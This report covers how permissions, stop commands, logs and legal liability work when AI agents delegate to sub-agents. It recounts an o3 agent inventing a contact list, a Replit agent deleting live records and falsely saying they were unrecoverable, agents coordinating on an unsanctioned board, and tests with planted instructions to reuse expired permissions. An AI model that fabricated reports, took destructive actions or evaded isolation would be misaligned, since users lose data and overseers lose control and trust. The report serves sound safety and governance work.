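Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions, later withdrawal and question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted as right only if the model answered both cases correctly. Four open models got 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right when given an extract of the history of up to 256 tokens, and 15 or 16 when a trusted program also supplied the current decision. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extract. The extracts GPT-5.6 received were identical within each pair, so no model could have used them to tell the two cases apart.

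In a harder test, two of the models had to keep their own notes, limited to 1,024 tokens, as events arrived. The table shows how many of 96 pairs each model answered correctly.

| Model | From its own notes | From the full history | From an exact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 | 90 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 | 86 | 88 |

The exact record would have fitted within the space limit, so the notes failed because of what the models wrote. Even when the notes were adequate, the model sometimes answered incorrectly. A program reading Gemma's notes on expiring permissions made the right decisions in 30 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those pairs correctly.

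In a last test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 cases. A check outside the model blocked all eight in one set, though it didn't improve Qwen's judgment. In the other set, which had no such check, all eight were carried out. All these cases were artificial and involved few models, but the results support keeping the record of delegation in a database and using it to decide whether to allow each action before it runs.

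### Four ways to make a withdrawal effective

| Method | When the old permission stops working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived grants | When the grant expires | Agents can keep acting until then |
| Central check at each action | At the next action | Agents can't act if the checker is unreachable |
| Cascading cancellation | When the signal has stopped each agent | Misses queued actions and copied credentials |
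| Generation numbers | When the service learns the new number | Every service has to store and compare numbers |

A grant that lasts five minutes still works for up to five minutes after the user withdraws it, which is fine for reading logs but long enough for C to deploy. Expiry, however, also works for an agent that nobody can reach. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a sub-agent's grant to expire no later than its parent's, and requires each grant to record the longest acceptable delay before a withdrawal takes effect. For high-risk permissions, it combines short-lived grants with a live check.

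The live check is the best method for deployment, but it must happen immediately before the action. If C's command waits in a queue for ten minutes after the checker approves it, the approval may be out of date. Cascading cancellation is a useful addition because it avoids wasting money on work that no longer has a purpose, but given Khan's results, it shouldn't be the only protection.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

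Users rarely think to withdraw a permission that an agent has finished with. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that withdraws these permissions automatically for coding agents. In one example, an agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to a second. It starts with access only to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that phase of the task. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle, removes it from the list of tools shown to the model, and refuses any later attempt to use it.

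The signal to withdraw a permission has to come from something the model doesn't control, such as a test that PORTICO itself started. PORTICO ignores the model's own statements that it has finished a step, so they can't trigger a withdrawal or extend a permission. After a withdrawal, the model may still remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new handle.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of the main test. PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reread a file, while the other version allowed them all. In six further tests, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired permission to change files, alter version history or contact outside servers. All six actions succeeded without withdrawal, and none succeeded with PORTICO. These results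 follow from the design, so they confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how often old permissions cause harm.

Withdrawing permissions automatically can prevent agents from finishing tasks. In 42 combinations of model and task on real code projects, agents finished 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some tasks failed because PORTICO withdrew access too early, and others because the agent didn't ask for it again. In a separate run with the study's main model, agents completed all 14 tasks either way, so the effect varies with the model and the quality of the task description.

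PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If several sub-agents share it, a call it approved before permission was withdrawn could still take effect afterwards, unless the software checks the handle again just before executing the call.

### Replacement, forking and rollback

A harness may replace an agent while the old one is still active. Suppose B stops responding during the repair and the harness starts a new version, B2, with the same permissions. If B was only slow, both may deploy. In their paper on agents that modify themselves, Zhu and Wang address this problem by giving every version a new generation number and keeping the current number in a ledger, which is checked before each protected action. A single update locks out B and activates B2, because a crash between two separate updates could leave both active or neither.

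When an agent forks into several successors, the same update locks out the original and activates all of them. Some permissions must have only one holder, so at most one successor gets each of those.

Rollback can bring back a permission that the user has withdrawn. If the harness restores a copy of B from an hour ago, the copy may contain a permission to deploy that ended half an hour ago, along with an outdated count of irreversible actions. In Zhu and Wang's system, the restored copy gets a new generation number and needs a new authorisation, even if its code is identical to the old version's. It doesn't regain any budget that earlier versions used.

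Withdrawing a permission also withdraws every permission derived from it. An agent that was offline at the time may return with a stored grant that looks valid, but the grant will fail the check because its history includes the withdrawn permission.

The researchers wrote 32 test decisions and ran each through two interfaces, and all 64 results were as expected. The system also passed 16 tests in which the program crashed partway through an update and 32 in which requests competed. They then connected it to two public self-modifying systems, using one modified agent from each, and got the same decisions. Like their work on quiescence, these tests examine whether the software follows its rules, and the rules protect only actions that go through the check.

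### How OpenClaw resets and stops

OpenClaw's documentation describes two commands that reach sub-agents. One, a full reset of a conversation, first cancels the unfinished sub-agents that belong to it, including those that report to a different agent from the one that controls them. If OpenClaw can't cancel all of them, it reports a failure before clearing the conversation, so the user can check the remaining tasks and try again. If OpenClaw cleared the conversation first, the user could lose track of agents that were still working.

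Cancelling an agent with the stop command also cancels its descendants, and a stop in the main chat applies to all the sub-agents started for that requester. In the repair case, one command would therefore cancel A, B and C. The page doesn't describe a way to block the agents' actions at the services they use, so a deployment that C has already sent to the production server might still finish.

OpenClaw can also withdraw one permission from running agents without stopping them. If an operator lowers the limit on how deeply agents can be nested, existing sub-agents deeper than the new limit lose the tools for starting more sub-agents.

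### Who should be able to stop whom

The user should be able to stop the whole tree of agents, and a parent should be able to stop any of its descendants. This matches how permissions pass down. In Choi and colleagues' model, only the agent that gave a permission can withdraw that grant, and in VERA the organisation that delegated must sign the withdrawal. A sub-agent has given its sibling no permissions, so it should have to ask their shared parent to stop that sibling. OpenClaw did not require this when Cai and colleagues tested it.

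The right to withdraw permission can't belong only to the direct parent, though. If B crashes after starting C, somebody above B has to be able to stop C. Under the cascading rule, the user can stop C by withdrawing B's permission.

A program that monitors the agents for danger should probably be able to pause any of them, but not to restart them or grant them permissions. A mistaken pause usually delays the work, which is less serious than the harm that could continue after a mistaken restart. Only the user, or someone the user has named, should lift a stop that the user imposed.

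A stop also has to apply to agents that don't exist yet. If the user pauses the tree and B starts a new sub-agent a second later, that sub-agent wouldn't receive a signal sent only to agents that were already running. The stop status therefore belongs in the shared record that the harness reads before it starts any agent.

### The costs of stopping

Stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing. Suppose C has updated four of ten servers when the user stops it. Some customers now get the new version while others get the old one. If the new version stores orders in a different format, the old version may be unable to read them. Interrupting a change to a database can cause even more harm.

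Developers can decide in advance, for each risky action, whether a stop should let it finish, undo it or freeze it. C could deploy in stages, with a safe stopping point after each one. The harness could also hold a recovery permission that allows only a return to the previous release and takes effect only after a stop. An emergency stop should still be able to override these arrangements, because an agent controlled by an attacker could claim to be in the middle of a delicate operation.

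Live checks also take time, but not much. Khan built a gate outside the framework and required every action to pass through it. In a simulated customer-service task, the gate added about one millisecond per write and didn't refuse any legitimate writes. It could handle about 12,000 requests per second on one machine. A model usually needs seconds to choose its next action, so a user would not notice the delay. A checker in another data centre would take longer, though probably still far less time than the model.

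An outage is a more serious problem. If the central checker fails, the harness has to either block every action that needs a check or let agents act on permissions that the user may have withdrawn. Blocking is the right default for deployments and deletions. A grant to read logs that stays valid for a few minutes without a check would let A continue its diagnosis while the checker recovers.

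## Reporting back and responsibility

When a sub-agent finishes or somebody stops it, the parent has to decide what to do next, often from the sub-agent's last message alone. Suppose B ends with "Fixed the duplicate orders and deployed. All tests pass." Even if this is true, the parent doesn't learn that B used one of the two remaining irreversible actions, that the enforcement point refused C the database console, or that C is still running. The parent may then plan two more deployments, tell another sub-agent to use the console, and report to the user that the work is finished.

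The message may also be false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A parent that reads "all tests pass" could be misled in the same way unless it also gets the result directly from the test program.

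When Claude Code checks the work a sub-agent returns, it can add a warning to a dangerous result, but the warning is not an account of what the sub-agent did.

### A return record for sub-agent B

The harness could attach a return record to B's final message. For B, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Duplicate orders fixed in release 212 | B |
| Actions taken | 2 files changed, 46 tests run, 3 writes to staging, 1 deployment to production at 14:32 | Harness |
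| Refusals | C's request for the database console at 13:50, outside B's grant | Enforcement point |
| Irreversible actions | 1 used by B, 0 by C, 1 left for the whole task | Shared counter |
| Actions with unknown outcome | None | Shared counter |
| Risk score | Up from 0.6 to 0.7 because of the refusal | Harness |
| Sensitive data seen | Customers' email addresses, in the parent's brief | Harness |
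| Rules in doubt | Does the ban on altering the customer table cover adding an index? B has not added one. | B |
| Still running | C, testing release 212 on staging; a restart of the service, scheduled for midnight | Harness |

B writes only two of the nine entries, and the parent should treat those two as claims. Software fills in the other seven from its own records, so the parent gets them even if B crashes or an injected instruction has misled it.

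B can use the field for rules in doubt instead of guessing. Adding an index makes searches faster and changes the table's structure but none of the customers' data, so B can't tell whether the user meant to forbid it. The parent doesn't know either, so it should pass the question on to the user.

A parent agent must not treat a blank field in a sub-agent's report as a sign that nothing went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. When the chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent sees that the departure airport is missing and asks for it. Similarly, "none" under refusals should mean that the enforcement point reported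 no refusals, and the parent should stop and check if the field is blank.

The record should also go to the task's shared storage, where the user can read it, because B's parent may have crashed or lost its context by the time B finishes. The parent should receive C's entries as the harness wrote them, rather than B's paraphrase of them. The record can stay short because the output of all 46 tests is in the log.

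### What the log must contain

The return record helps the parent continue. A log has to serve an investigator who may arrive months later and needs to trace an action to a person. Suppose customers discover that release 212 charged them twice. The log entry for the deployment would give the time, the exact command and the result, along with five facts about its origin:

| Fact | Entry | What the investigator could not tell without it |
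|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | B, first run | Whether A, B or a replacement for B deployed |
| Parent | The first agent | Which agent gave B the task |
| Grant | Grant 14, derived from the user's grant 9 | Whether B had permission, and where it came from |
| Rule version | Version 2 | Which rules applied at 14:32 |
| Approval | The user, at 14:29, for release 212 | Whether a person agreed to this deployment or to a different one |

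The investigator can follow the grants from B back to the user. Without the rule version, the investigator might excuse an action that broke a rule at 14:32 because the user relaxed that rule at 14:40. The approval entry should include the text that the user saw, because a user who approved "a small fix" may not have known that it changed how customers pay.

Identifying the agent that caused an outcome does not always identify the person who authorised it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three possible causes. Several people may share the account the agent uses, the agent may work for several people without recording whom each task was for, or the organisation's identity system may not link the agent to an accountable owner. It therefore recommends giving every running copy of an agent a separate identity tied to a named person. If A, B and C all use the same deployment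 key, the production server's log shows only the key, not which of them used it.

The log should include failed attempts too. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that logs should let a team reconstruct what an agent attempted as well as what the controls allowed and blocked. If the log omits blocked attempts, an agent that tried to access the customer table three times looks the same as one that never tried.

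These records also matter in court. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), people who want to escape liability for someone who acted on their behalf usually argue that the relationship never existed or that the other person exceeded their authority. The parent and grant entries would provide evidence on both points.

Lineage, the record of which agent started which, does not cover every way that agents influence each other. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had shared messages and files on an unsanctioned board during the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. The log should therefore also record what each agent reads from and writes to shared files and message boards.

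### Why the agent should not write the log

An agent can report only what is in its context, and compaction may have removed some of it. The agent may also believe that a command failed when it succeeded. An attacker could inject an instruction to leave out a log entry, and if the agent can edit the log, it can also change older entries.

The enforcement point handles the command itself, so it can record the command before it runs and the result afterwards, even if the agent is wrong about what happened. Muruaga's gateway also refuses any action it can't record. Agents should not have permission to write to the log or delete from it.

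An agent's explanation of why it acted is worth keeping if the log labels it as the agent's own statement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows, but calls that reasoning one of the best tools available for understanding its decisions.

A log written by the harness also has gaps. It records B's deployment command and the server's response, but not everything the new release then did to customers' data. Investigators need the production server's log for that, and the two logs should use the same identifier for each action. The log also has to be readable. The framework suggests periodically asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished task from its records, and measuring how long they take and what they miss.

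### When the work crosses into another organisation

Suppose B asks an agent at the database vendor to restart a server that the vendor runs. Each company can log only its own side. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that the companies agree on a common system of agent identities and a shared log that reveals tampering, and that each company sign the records of its own agents. A signature keeps a company from secretly changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the action happened.

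The companies also need to agree on what their terms mean. "Authorised" could mean that a person approved the restart, or only that B's grant allows B to request it. A mistake is harder to correct between companies than within one, because the user can't simply order the vendor to reverse what it has done.

The framework's most useful principle for delegation is that another agent's output does not prove authorisation. If B writes "the user has approved the restart", the vendor's agent should look up the approval instead of relying on B's statement. The principle applies equally between B and C, because B's brief looks to C like a request from the user.

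An agent's authority also has to be current. In one of the framework's examples, a company lets an agent spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The framework recommends checking authorisation again at every privileged step and using stop signals that reach sub-agents. These controls come from research and industry practice, and the framework includes no tests of them.

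### How the law treats a human sub-agent

In the law of agency, an agent is someone who carries out a task for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines a sub-agent as someone an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. The sub-agent is also an agent of the principal and owes the principal duties directly.

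If the agents in the repair case were people, the parent would answer to the user for B's work. Suppose B forgot to tell C about the ban, and C changed the customer table. The Restatement requires agents to follow the lawful instructions they have received, and C never received this one. The user's complaint would probably be against B and the parent, who knew of the ban or should have asked.

Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, however, an agent who lawfully appoints a sub-agent is not responsible to third parties for what the sub-agent does. If B were a human sub-agent, a customer who lost data through B's mistake would have to seek compensation from B or the user instead of the parent.

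*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. The general rule is that an agent may not appoint a sub-agent. Kolt cites exceptions for when the agent reasonably believes the principal consents, and for when an emergency requires action and the agent can't reach the principal. When a product starts sub-agents on its own, it is doubtful whether the user has consented in this sense. A grant that states how many layers of delegation it allows would settle the question in advance.

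Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should disclose information only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives a reason to include the human. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the knowledge relates to the agent's duties. If courts applied this to AI, the user could be held to know about a data leak that A found in the logs and never reported.

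In this body of law, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But an outsider who reasonably believes the agent still has authority can continue to hold the principal to the agent's acts. A company that withdraws B's permission to order work from the database vendor should therefore tell both B and the vendor.

### Where the comparison fails

The rules of agency assume that the agent is a person or an organisation with legal rights and duties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control. B can't be a defendant and owns nothing it could use to pay compensation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an AI agent can't owe a duty, so the law has to place the duty on somebody else.

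The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't make B more careful. Kolt argues that agency law mainly addresses disloyal agents, whereas AI agents often do harm because they aren't competent at an unfamiliar task. If an agent changes the customer table because a summary left out the ban, it isn't being disloyal, and a bonus or penalty wouldn't have made it aware of the ban.

Agency law could reward carelessness if applied too literally. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could then avoid liability by failing to control their AI.

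Kolt prefers another part of the Restatement, which makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to keep control. Such liability normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. The limit may matter less when agents lose rules. Several studies have now measured how often this happens when agents compact their context or brief a sub-agent, so a company can hardly call such a loss unforeseeable.

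Others would change the law further. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (2025), Lee argues for adapting the tools of agency law instead of abandoning them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal for strict liability (liability without proof of fault), in which the developer and the deployer can both count as principals. But every approach needs somebody to hold liable, and an article abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports that five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, fail when nobody can identify the developer or the deployer.

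### What the user, the deployer and the developer should answer for

In the repair case, the user is the engineer who gives the task. The deployer is the company that runs the service and put the agent to work. The developer is whoever built the model or the harness, which may be two firms. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. On that basis, the duties might look like this:

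| | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the standing rules, individual approvals | Instructions to do something unlawful, or ignoring a clear warning |
| Deployer | Grants, credentials, budgets, logs, staff | Permissions that are too wide, shared accounts, missing logs, nobody to respond to alerts |
| Developer | The model, the harness and its default settings | Limits that disappear at a hand-off, stop commands that don't stop, misleading claims about safety |

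*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's scope, missing logs and failure to respect a withdrawn permission. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The platform where the agent acts would be responsible for careless security and for refusing valid credentials without giving a reason.

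Suppose the parent's brief leaves out the ban, and C changes the customer table. The user stated the ban clearly and had no say in the brief. The developer could have built a harness that copies standing rules to every sub-agent. The deployer could have set the database to block writes to the table, which would have worked with any harness. So the deployer and the developer should bear most of the responsibility. The deployer's share would be smaller if the developer had promised that sub-agents inherit all rules.

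### Which duties apply now

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and effective human oversight for high-risk systems, but these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that repairs an ordinary online shop may never be covered.

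The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes sooner, as member states must write it into national law by December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system learns after its release. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect. The directive doesn't prescribe a particular log for agents, but this presumption gives developers a strong reason to keep one they can hand over to a court. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability.

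*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, finds that existing US law doesn't account for autonomous agents. The proposed AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms. For now, a deployer that wants a complete log from its supplier should write that into the contract.

### When every step had approval

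Even with careful logs and approvals, people may overlook the overall result. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) explains that users authorise a task and software checks single operations, but the harm appears only in the outcome. A user could approve 47 operations in a row without seeing their combined effect.

Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent. He set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives and created 4,000 fake user records. It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't recover the data. Huang blames a long series of operations that each looked plausible and nothing stopped. This is only part of the explanation, because deleting live records is also a single step that an enforcement point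 could have blocked.

In the repair case, the user could approve three requests that are each reasonable but together destroy the orders and every copy of them. B asks to pause the nightly backup because it slows down the tests. C asks to empty a full disk, which happens to hold the older backups. B then asks to rebuild the orders database. Muruaga's list of prohibited combinations would catch this only if somebody had thought of that combination beforehand.

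One remedy is to show the user, with every request, what the whole delegation tree has already changed. The harness can get this information from the log. The third request would then show that the backups are paused and the old copies are gone.

Another approach is to check the outcome as well as the operations. Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind not to delegate a task unless software can verify its result. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude much useful work, since nobody can specify every detail of a good repair. But the user can usually name a few conditions that must stay true throughout the task, such as "a working backup exists" and "no customer record has changed". The harness can test these before each irreversible action and refuse the action if any fails.

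If the harm happens anyway, the log may show no decisive mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this diffuse causation, and concludes that investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group. It therefore advises organisations to decide before the work starts which person will answer for the result. In the repair case, the company that runs the service should name that person rather than leave the blame with whoever happened to approve the last step.
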